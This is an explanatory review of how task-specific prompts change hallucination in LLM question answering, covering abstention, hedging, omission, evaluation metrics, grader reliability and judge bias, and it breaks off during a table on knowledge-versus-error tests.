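# Do Task-Specific Prompts Reduce Hallucination in Question Answering, or Only Change Its Form?

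## What is prompt conditioning, and what counts as an unsupported claim?

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on very large collections of writing, it can answer questions in fluent prose, but some of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), uses the word hallucination for output that is factually incorrect, contradicts itself, or has no reliable basis. One inexpensive remedy is prompt conditioning, which means changing a model's answers by adding an instruction, setting a condition or rewording the question, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

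*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" to illustrate a false answer, "Haruki Murakami". The winner was the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse. Suppose a model gives the false answer, and two users then change the prompt. One adds a sentence that permits "I don't know", and the model replies "I don't know". The other rewords the question as "To whom did the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature go?", and the model replies "Jon Fosse". Both changes reduce the count of false answers by one, but only the second user learns who won.

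Liu and colleagues ask what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means. If a new prompt cuts a model's false answers from 100 to 60, the other 40 may now be true answers, refusals, vaguer statements, or errors that the grader misses. Telling these outcomes apart takes more than one measure.

### How a prompt changes an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) writes this as p(r | c), the probability of response r given prompt c. Changing the prompt can change the probability of every response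 without changing the weights.

For a question with one right answer, every response is correct, wrong or an abstention (a reply that declines to answer). The three probabilities add up to one:

P(correct | c) + P(abstain | c) + P(wrong | c) = 1

If a new prompt lowers the probability of a wrong answer, the probabilities of a correct answer and an abstention must together rise by the same amount, but the split between them can vary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plain Nobel question yields a correct answer with probability 0.30, an abstention with 0.05 and a wrong answer with 0.65. Permission to abstain might change these to 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, while rewording the question might change them to 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Permission to abstain then leaves fewer wrong answers than rewording does, but it also lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.25, whereas rewording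 raises it to 0.70.

Where "I don't know" goes in the bookkeeping therefore matters a great deal. In one of their mathematical models Kalai and colleagues class it as a valid response, next to the correct answer. They point out the consequence themselves: a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. (Models usually guess instead, in their account partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.)

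An instruction in a prompt is simply more text in the context c of p(r | c), and no separate mechanism enforces it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". Despite that condition, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts in May 2025. The same prompt can produce different answers because the software often draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

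Some systems enforce abstention from outside the model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) with a gate that blocks the output when a score passes a threshold. Only the system prompt is prompt conditioning, so a result for the two combined cannot be credited to the prompt alone.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a prompt that adds no information cannot teach the model a fact. It can, however, affect which answers reach the user. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that its prompts target the decision to answer or abstain and leave the model's factual competence unchanged. Rewording can also bring out an answer that the weights already hold but that the first wording failed to elicit. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compares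 such failures to a well-known effect in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

### Two meanings of "unsupported"

In Liu and colleagues' history of the term, hallucination first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began to answer questions from what they had learned in training, the word came to cover false statements about the world. Surveys now tend to distinguish two categories. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a factuality hallucination as a departure from known facts about the world, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and a faithfulness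 hallucination as a departure from the text or instructions the user supplied. In its example of the second, a model is given a passage on the harm plastic does to marine life and concludes that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, which may well be true but is not mentioned in the passage.

A claim can be true without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games were held according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". That answer is true but contradicts the document. "Mars" would have been faithful but false, and "Cape Town" would have been neither faithful nor true.

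The example also shows how a prompt can replace one kind of error with the other. An instruction to rely only on the document makes the model more likely to answer "Mars" instead of "Paris". Graders will record this as an improvement if they check answers against the document, but as a new mistake if they check them against real-world facts. The two checks give the same result when the document is accurate, so the distinction is easy to overlook in ordinary use.

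Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state its reference (the documents or facts that settle what is true), which parts of it the model could see, and which source prevails when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The rule is clear but coarse for long answers, because an answer with one false claim out of twenty gets the same label as one with all twenty false.

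Bang and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. They treat plain factual error as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They argue that this answer is out of date but not a hallucination. A test that only compares answers with a current reference list would still mark it wrong. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, because newer information would fix this error and a better habit of abstaining might not. It is harder to apply in a test, because the relevant passage could be anywhere in an enormous body of training text.

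Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers about text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. They found that 40% of the papers treated any factual error as a hallucination, however confident the model sounded. Another 35% required the error to be confident or plausible, 21% meant output unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. If "Haruki Murakami" is the wrong answer, a prompt that changed it to "I am not sure, but maybe Haruki Murakami" could remove the hallucination under the second definition but not under the first.

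"Unsupported claim" is the broadest workable term for a statement that neither the supplied text nor established fact supports. It becomes a hallucination when the model presents it as fact. Under a strict reading of this definition, neither "Paris" nor "Mars" is an unsupported claim, since each is supported by either the text or established fact. A particular study may check answers against only one of these, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing which. In closed-book question answering, the model receives no text and answers from what it learned in training, so a study can check its answers only against established facts.

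### The kinds of prompt

A fixed prompt is one instruction or template used for every question. A per-question prompt is an instruction, template or rewording chosen or written for each question. Four of the five kinds below are usually fixed.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | "Give the most likely factual answer. If uncertain, say: I don't know." |
| Restriction to supplied text | "Answer only from the passage below. If the answer is not there, write ABSTAIN." |
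| Stated penalty | "A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake costs 9, and 'I don't know' earns 0." |
| Step-by-step instructions | "Explain step by step which rate is higher, Bank A's 3% or Bank B's 4%." |
| Per-question rewording or routing | "Who got it in 2023?" becomes "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" |

The wording of the first example comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared it with bare instructions such as "Return a concise answer only." Such instructions leave a model little room to express doubt, so a prompt that permits doubt can look effective merely because it removes that restriction.

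The penalty in the third row follows a proposal by Kalai and colleagues and is set so that a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Zong and colleagues use a different scale in their main comparison, with one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. In their experiments, they describe the points only in the prompt and don't use the totals to retrain the model.

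With step-by-step instructions, also known as chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The bank example is adapted from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends the technique because it exposes flawed logic. Alansari and Luqman classify it as a reasoning method, separate from prompting. But it is prompt conditioning by the definition above, because it changes the input and not the weights.

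For the last row, *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) defines five ways a second model can rewrite a question: paraphrasing it, simplifying its syntax, resolving vague references, expanding it with relevant details, or defining its technical terms. Routing means that a program selects the treatment for each question based on the question's features. In one example, a model miscounts a set of integers as eight because the question leaves the lower bound ambiguous. The program selects expansion, the rewritten question states the bounds, and the model returns the correct count, nine.

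This helps the user, but the improvement comes from changing the question. Kim and colleagues use rewording as a diagnostic and allow only paraphrases that add no hints, so that a corrected answer must come from the model. Expanding the question or adding definitions does add hints, so success with these methods is weaker evidence about what the model had already stored.

Real prompts also mix these kinds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user means, and then give a single answer. It also tells the model twice to admit when it does not know. The template is fixed, but the paraphrases vary by question. If wrong answers became rarer, the paraphrasing, the instruction to admit ignorance, or both could be the cause.

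### What can happen to an error

Suppose again that the plain question produced "Haruki Murakami". After a change of prompt the error can take any of these forms:

| Form | New reply to the Nobel question |
|---|---|
| Corrected | "Jon Fosse." |
| Withheld | "I don't know." |
| Hedged | "Possibly Haruki Murakami, but I am not certain." |
| Omitted | "The Swedish Academy chooses the winner and announces the name in October." |
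| Moved to another claim | "Jon Fosse, the Swedish novelist." |
| Stated more convincingly | "Haruki Murakami, whom the Academy honoured for his novels of alienation after years among the favourites." |

Only correction gives the user the information they asked for. When the model withholds an answer, the user at least knows it is missing and can look elsewhere. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents hallucinated content but adds no factual knowledge.

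Graders disagree most about hedged answers. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark graded by people, labels a cautious answer "no hallucination". Similarly, Kim and colleagues put low-confidence answers in a separate class with abstentions, because the user has been warned. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and hold that the second can be tested only if the model gives a probability, such as 70%. All three positions are defensible, but a prompt that made the model add "possibly" to every answer, right or wrong, would do well under the first two without helping the user tell which answers to doubt.

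Omissions are harder to notice. The reply about the Swedish Academy contains no false statement, but it doesn't indicate that anything is missing. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions (2026)*, which examines replies to people seeking mental health support, treats omission as a failure as serious as hallucination and harder for users to recognise. Vagueness is a partial omission. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true but gives less information. It may be the right answer if the model has information only about the season, but it leaves out useful detail if the model has the exact day.

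A grader who checks only the main answer can miss an error that has moved to another part of the reply. In the table, the name is now right but the nationality is wrong, so a test that only checks for "Jon Fosse" passes the reply.

In the last form, the false claim remains and the model adds reasons to support it. Kim and colleagues describe how a model can elaborate on a mistaken premise to keep its text coherent, which is known as snowballing. They regard confident errors as more dangerous because nothing in the wording prompts the reader to check. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, raises the same concern about medicine, where unwarranted certainty can lead clinicians to trust a wrong answer. A count of wrong answers would not change, even though the user is worse off.

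All six forms begin with a wrong answer, but a new prompt also affects questions the model was getting right. Permission to abstain can turn a correct answer into "I don't know". Rewording can also cause errors. *Same Question, Different Answers* describes models that answer the original wording correctly but fail on a paraphrase.

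## How can a real reduction be told apart from a change of form?

A fair test of a prompt counts both the wrong answers the prompt removes and the correct answers it loses. For short questions with one right answer, researchers count correct answers (C), wrong answers (W) and abstentions (A), which add up to the total number of questions (N). They then combine these counts into several rates.

| Measure | Formula | What a reader learns from it |
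|---|---|---|
| Error over all questions | W / N | How often a user gets a wrong answer |
| Error among answered | W / (C + W) | How often an answer is wrong, when the model gives one |
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | How often the model answers |
| Wrong share of non-correct replies | W / (W + A) | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |
| Over-abstention | (correct before, abstained now) / (correct before) | How many right answers the new prompt turned into "I don't know" |

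Detecting over-abstention takes more data than detecting the other four, because the totals for a single prompt cannot show whether the model would have been right on a question it declined. A researcher has to run two prompts on the same questions and compare the results question by question.

### One thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under a plain prompt and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Prompts A and B both permit "I don't know". The table shows invented results for both prompts and for a control, in which a program replaces 250 randomly chosen answers from the plain prompt with "I don't know".

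| | Plain prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 | 500 | 450 |
| Wrong | 400 | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Abstained | 0 | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| Coverage | 100% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Error over all questions | 40% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Error among answered | 40% | 29.4% | 33.3% | 40% |
| Wrong share of non-correct replies | 100% | 62.5% | 50% | 54.5% |
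| Net score, 100 × (C − W) / N | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| F1, 2C / (N + C + W) | 60.0% | 64.9% | 57.1% | 51.4% |

Both prompts cut error over all questions from 40% to 25%, so a paper that reported only this rate would make them look equally good. But A still gives 600 correct answers, while B gives 500. Error among answered questions correctly ranks A above B, at 29.4% for A and 33.3% for B.

The order reverses when the measure is the share of non-correct replies that are wrong. Each correct answer that becomes an abstention adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, which lowers the rate. If B had kept the 100 correct answers it lost, its rate would have been 62.5%, the same as A's. Even the random control has a lower rate than A, although it discarded 150 correct answers without regard to the questions.

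### What current benchmarks report

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a rate of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and unanswered questions. The company's page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula.

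The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. The 26% is a share of the 84% of replies that were not correct, so wrong answers made up about 22% of all replies. When the model gave an answer, it was therefore wrong more often than right.

The rate is useful for describing what different models do when they fail to produce the right answer, but it works badly for comparing two prompts on one model. It treats every reply that isn't correct as a question the model could not answer, yet the model could answer the 100 questions that B lost. Partial credit causes another problem. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is 24.8, where "25" counts as partially correct. If a prompt made 100 of A's correct answers imprecise enough to count as only partially correct, accuracy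 would fall from 60% to 50%, but the hallucination rate would appear to improve from 62.5% to 50%.

The benchmark's main metric is a net score, which the 2025 paper called the Omniscience Index. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and abstentions and partial answers count as zero. A scores well above B on this index. Its weakness is that a model could rank highly by never answering. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

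In autumn 2026, different models led the version 1.1 leaderboard on different measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score (54). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2025. Jackson and colleagues instruct every model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, so none of these results shows how a model performs with a plain prompt.

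*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a second closed-book benchmark. It cuts OpenAI's 4,326 SimpleQA questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates, ambiguous questions and faulty reference answers. A model judge grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, which simplifies to the formula in the table.

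F1 and the net score disagree about prompt B. By net score B beats the plain prompt, 25 to 20, but by F1 it does worse, 57.1% to 60%. B removed 150 wrong answers and lost 100 correct ones, which is a good exchange only if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. That depends on the user, so no single score can settle it for everyone. (Stating such a price to the model in the prompt is a technique of its own.)

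Accuracy on attempted questions needs to be reported with coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, for example, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5 on 53.8%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, so GPT-5 gave more than 2.5 times as many correct answers.

More abstention can also prevent many errors while losing few correct answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 on closed-book questions. GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% and o3 on 1.9%. GPT-5's accuracy was 1.3 points lower, but its wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to about 31%, or roughly eight fewer errors for each correct answer lost. *KGHaluBench* (2026) offers a closer comparison, because Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the people, places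 and other subjects in the test correctly. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's 58.7%, almost entirely because Llama abstained far more often. However, both papers compare different models, which may differ in factual knowledge, so testing the effect of a prompt requires using the same model throughout.

### Comparison at equal coverage

Any prompt that makes a model abstain more will remove some wrong answers, even if the model abstains at random. Comparing the prompt with random abstention at the same coverage shows how many wrong answers would have been removed anyway. At B's coverage of 75%, random abstention leaves 450 correct and 300 wrong answers. B leaves 500 correct and 250 wrong, so it does better than chance.

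Perfect selection sets the other limit. If all 250 of B's abstentions fell on questions the model was getting wrong, 600 correct and 150 wrong answers would remain. Error among answered can therefore range from 40% with random abstention to 20% with perfect selection, unless the prompt also corrects some answers or spoils others. B's 33.3% is a third of the way from random to perfect. At A's coverage of 85%, random abstention would leave 510 correct and 340 wrong answers, and perfect selection would leave 600 and 250, which are A's actual totals. Both prompts have the same error over all questions, but A's result matches perfect selection, while B's is closer to random abstention.

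The same check works on published results. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B learned to abstain through further training, not through a prompt. The model then abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions. Random abstention at that rate would have removed about 55% of its correct answers. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so it was mostly abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

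Because A and B differ in coverage, comparing them directly requires removing some of A's answers until 750 remain, the number B answered. Random removal leaves A's error rate among answered questions at 29.4%, with about 529 correct and 221 wrong answers, which is better than B's 500 correct and 250 wrong. Removing the answers with the lowest confidence scores would improve A's result further, provided the scores help predict which answers are right.

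*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes such comparisons across a range of coverage levels. In its tests, a model answers from retrieved passages. A smaller model then decides whether to release each answer, based on the main model's confidence and on whether the passages hold enough information to answer the question. Moving the cut-off for release changes the coverage, so accuracy can be plotted as a curve against coverage. Among the answers released, the share that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, and the information about the passages helped at most coverage levels. Because the comparison holds coverage fixed, extra abstention cannot explain the gain. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on similar information could make it abstain more, but it also gave fewer correct answers.

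A prompt usually yields just one point on such a curve, so a stricter control than random abstention is to rank the plain prompt's answers by confidence and drop the least confident until coverage matches that of the new prompt. If the remaining answers are as accurate as the new prompt's, the new wording has achieved no more than a simple confidence cut-off would.

### Outcome transitions

Equal coverage still leaves open which answers changed. Prompt A's totals would arise if all 600 correct answers survived and 150 wrong ones became abstentions. They would also arise from these changes:

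| Result under plain prompt | Correct under A | Wrong under A | Abstained under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 correct | 500 | 30 | 70 |
| 400 wrong | 100 | 220 | 80 |

Here prompt A corrects 100 wrong answers and loses 100 right ones, 70 to abstention and 30 to new errors. The totals are still 600, 250 and 150, so every rate in the earlier table is the same. Over-abstention, however, rises from zero to 70 out of 600, or 11.7%, because A no longer declines only questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. It brings out knowledge on some questions and causes errors or needless abstentions on others, and using it only where it helps might separate the two effects.

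*Do I Really Know?* (2026) bases a score on one cell of such a table, the number of questions a model got right before an intervention and refuses after it. Precision is the share of given answers that are correct. Recall is the share of questions known to the model that it still answers, and the paper uses the number from that cell to estimate how many it wrongly declines. Hallucination F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If all of B's 100 lost correct answers became abstentions, its precision would be 66.7% and its recall 83.3%, for a score of 74.1%. The plain prompt, with 60% precision and 100% recall, scores 75%. On this measure B is slightly worse than no intervention, although it removed 150 errors.

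Some answers change between two runs of the same prompt, which adds noise to transition tables. Totals partly hide this noise. A right answer may also have been a lucky guess, in which case a later abstention on that question is hardly a loss of knowledge. Running the plain prompt twice gives a baseline for run-to-run changes, and only changes beyond that baseline can count as effects of the new wording.

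*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) labels questions as answerable or unanswerable, so it doesn't need a second prompt. One unanswerable question gives a drug's dose for a dog as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions. These measures work well for questions that nobody could answer, but they are too strict for ordinary facts, where a model is right to decline an answerable question if it doesn't know the answer.

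Researchers can trace single claims in the same way. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier flags claims that conflict with medical guidelines and a rewriter revises them. An audit followed 59 claims that were truly false:

- 38 ended up corrected.
- 8 became narrower.
- 4 suffered new harm from the correction.
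- 6 remained unresolved.
- 1 resisted correction, and 2 had mixed outcomes.

Another 15 claims were correct, but the verifier rejected them and the rewriter turned them into errors. Overall, the system cut false content in final answers roughly tenfold, a large and real gain. However, the corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained. Comparing the number of errors before and after would not have revealed this.

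### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, so the three outcomes don't fit it well. The usual solution is to split the answer into separate claims, check each against a source, and count the results. FActScore, published in 2023, made this approach well known. It reports precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, followed in 2024 with an automatic checker called SAFE. OpenAI was still using prompts from both when it reported hallucination rates for its GPT-5 models.

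Precision alone rewards saying less. *VERISCORE* (2024) therefore adopts a combined measure from SAFE. If an answer contains n checkable claims and s of them have support, then

precision P = s / n, recall R = min(s / K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and VERISCORE sets it at the median number of claims per answer across all the models in the comparison. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Suppose that K is 20 and that the plain prompt produces 20 claims, 14 of them supported. Three different edits all bring precision to 100%:

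| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20 | 14 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Six errors corrected | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Six errors deleted | 14 | 14 | 100% | 70% | 82.4% |
| Only five safe claims kept | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 40% |

Three of the answers have perfect precision, but one of them has lost nine true claims along with the six false ones. Recall distinguishes them, but it depends on K, which is a median and so falls if most of the answers in a comparison become short. With K at 5, the last answer in the table would have perfect recall. A study of prompts should therefore fix K using the plain prompt's answers. Trivial facts also count as much as important ones towards recall, so a model can raise it by padding. A vaguer claim, such as "in the 1950s" in place of a year, still counts as one supported claim.

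Scoring answers against a list of facts they must contain deals with padding and some of the vagueness. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues have people list the essential facts for each question. A response counts as accurate only if it covers them all and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text on the painting, when the name was in black text below it. This check can therefore catch an error that has moved to a side detail.

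For long answers based on a document, the same benchmark uses a simpler safeguard. Besides checking whether the document supports each claim, model judges decide whether the reply addresses the request. For example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and a model replies that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document supports all of this, but the judges disqualify the reply and count it as inaccurate. In an earlier version of the test, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), disqualifying such replies lowered models' scores by 1–5%. The effect is small for ordinary models, but a prompt that pushes a model to be cautious could produce many more such replies.

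A score reported under a benchmark's name may not use that benchmark's measure. In *POaaS*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) test a system that edits each user's prompt, and report a rise from 16.6% to 22.0% on FActScore for a small Llama model. They took their inputs from FActScore, but instead of computing its claim-level precision, they had GPT-5 judge each whole answer as hallucinated or not. The rise therefore doesn't show whether the better answers contained corrected claims or just fewer claims.

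### How graders mislead

All these measures depend on a person, or more often a model, classifying each answer as correct, wrong or abstained. Graders can differ on a reply such as "Jon Fosse or Haruki Murakami, I'm not sure which" to the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize. It counts as "not attempted" under the instructions Haas and colleagues give their grader, because it doesn't settle on one name, while the rules in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) make it incorrect, because one of the names is wrong. If a prompt turned many plain wrong answers into replies like this, measured errors would fall sharply under the first set of rules and not at all under the second.

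The rules also differ for a reply that hedges but names a single candidate, such as "Possibly Haruki Murakami". Haas and colleagues count it as wrong if the candidate is false, because the reply still commits to an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues include expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers in their definition of abstention, so their judge could accept it. Error rates from the two benchmarks therefore measure different things.

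Models also abstain in unexpected wording. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same replies ten times with high randomness, then read the replies for which its marks varied most. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, the model replied that the show gives no exact number but makes clear he has been there a very long time. Other replies gave an approximate number or said that the information could not be found. The revised grading instructions include more examples of such evasions and state an acceptable range for each numerical answer. On the 1,073 questions then in the set, adding those ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change to the model. A two-point improvement from a new prompt is therefore no larger than the effect of changing how answers are marked.

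The revised instructions also tell the grader to ignore extra information that doesn't contradict the reference answer. This makes grading more consistent, but an answer like "Jon Fosse, the Swedish novelist" passes despite the wrong nationality.

String matching, which looks for the reference answer in the text of a reply, takes little compute and is repeatable. However, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that exact matching misses many correct answers from language models, and even more flexible comparisons with a reference can reject an answer that is right but less specific. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares a model judge with a string-based grader that looks for known variants of the answer and uses the first sentence to decide whether the model abstained. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, the string-based grader was right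 on 10% and the model judge on 86.7%. The choice of grader also changes the verdict on two of the study's main hypotheses.

Several studies have compared graders with human labels. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) covers short answers, including mathematical ones, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) covers answers about statutes. Some studies report kappa (κ), which measures agreement corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

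| What the grader decides | Grader | Agreement with reference labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a short answer is correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | κ = 0.97 and 0.93 with two people | *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* |
| Correct, wrong or abstained | Qwen3-30B | 97.1% | *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* |
| Correct, wrong or abstained | String matching | 83.8% | *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* |
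| Whether a reply abstains | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Whether a legal answer is correct | A language model | 88.3% | *Beyond Case Law* |
| Whether a document supports a long answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Whether a document supports a long answer | GPT-5 | 71.6% | Cheng and colleagues |

Model judges do very well on short answers with a clear reference and much worse on long ones. Even the high figures need careful interpretation. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* matched a human annotator on at least 98% of replies, but the annotator followed the same written rules. This agreement shows that the judge applies the rules consistently, but doesn't establish whether "X or Y" should count as wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two model graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Most of their disagreements involved answers that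 one of them had labelled partial or "other", and the study leaves answers with those labels out of its analysis. A prompt that encourages caution is likely to produce more of these answers.

A judge can also agree with people on most answers and still err mostly in one direction. The legal judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so its estimate of accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 72% when people graded the answers. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the law but not specific enough. If a new prompt made answers vaguer, the judge would make this mistake more often, which would distort the comparison between the old and new prompts as well as the accuracy estimate for each.

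A document judge can agree with people often and still miss most unsupported answers. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report imply that 68 of their 320 test answers contained unsupported material. GPT-5 caught 46 of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 10, even though it agreed with people more often than any other judge they tried, at 80.9%. It approved nearly every answer, and a judge that approved all of them would have agreed with people 79% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers.

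Finally, a judge may favour answers from its own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers without knowing which model had written them. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds a smaller effect in all four families it tests. Judges from the same family as a candidate gave it average support of 0.551, compared with 0.483 from other judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* reports that judges rated their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average.

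This bias does not always appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments matched people's about equally well on its own short answers and on GPT-4o's. The difference may arise because ranking overall quality leaves more room for taste than checking a name against a reference. When a test compares two prompts on one model, both sets of answers come from the same model family, so some of the bias should cancel out. Some may remain if one prompt moves the answers closer to the judge's own style.

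Using judges from different model families helps, but it also shows how much they disagree. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines whether a stored preference for short replies makes models leave out information that a user needs for a decision. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash judged whether each of 39,195 essential items was present, and they agreed on 82% of them (κ = 0.63). For answers from GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Luna marked 62% of the items as present and Qwen marked 82%, so the judge from the same family was stricter. The study counts an item as missing only when both judges mark it missing. The judges also agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer signals that it has left something out, but κ was only 0.25, not far above chance.

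## Can a prompt help when the model does not know the answer?

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because the prompt's wording failed to bring out a fact it holds. Kim and colleagues call an error a semantic illusion if an equivalent rewording corrects it, and a confabulation if it persists under every wording. Rewording can recover a fact only when the error is a semantic illusion.

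Nobody can test every wording, so repeated failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since an untried wording might succeed. A single success could also be a lucky guess. If each wording produces an independent guess with a 10% chance of being right, six wordings have a 47% chance of producing at least one right answer.

### Errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *HACK*. They gave three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, closed-book questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. Each prompt began with three solved examples (few-shot prompting). Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly and as unknown if none did. They set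 aside the remaining questions (less than 6%). By this test, the models knew about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers.

The researchers then put new text in front of the known questions, with one solved example instead of three. The table gives the share of these questions that the models then answered incorrectly. Each range covers the three models.

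| Setting | Added text | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ordinary requests for help, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", and engineered prompts that forbid speculation | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A character, such as a nervous speaker or a grandmother, asks for help with hard questions | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
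| Alice-Bob | A weaker student, Bob, only needs to pass a hard test, in a text with deliberate typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

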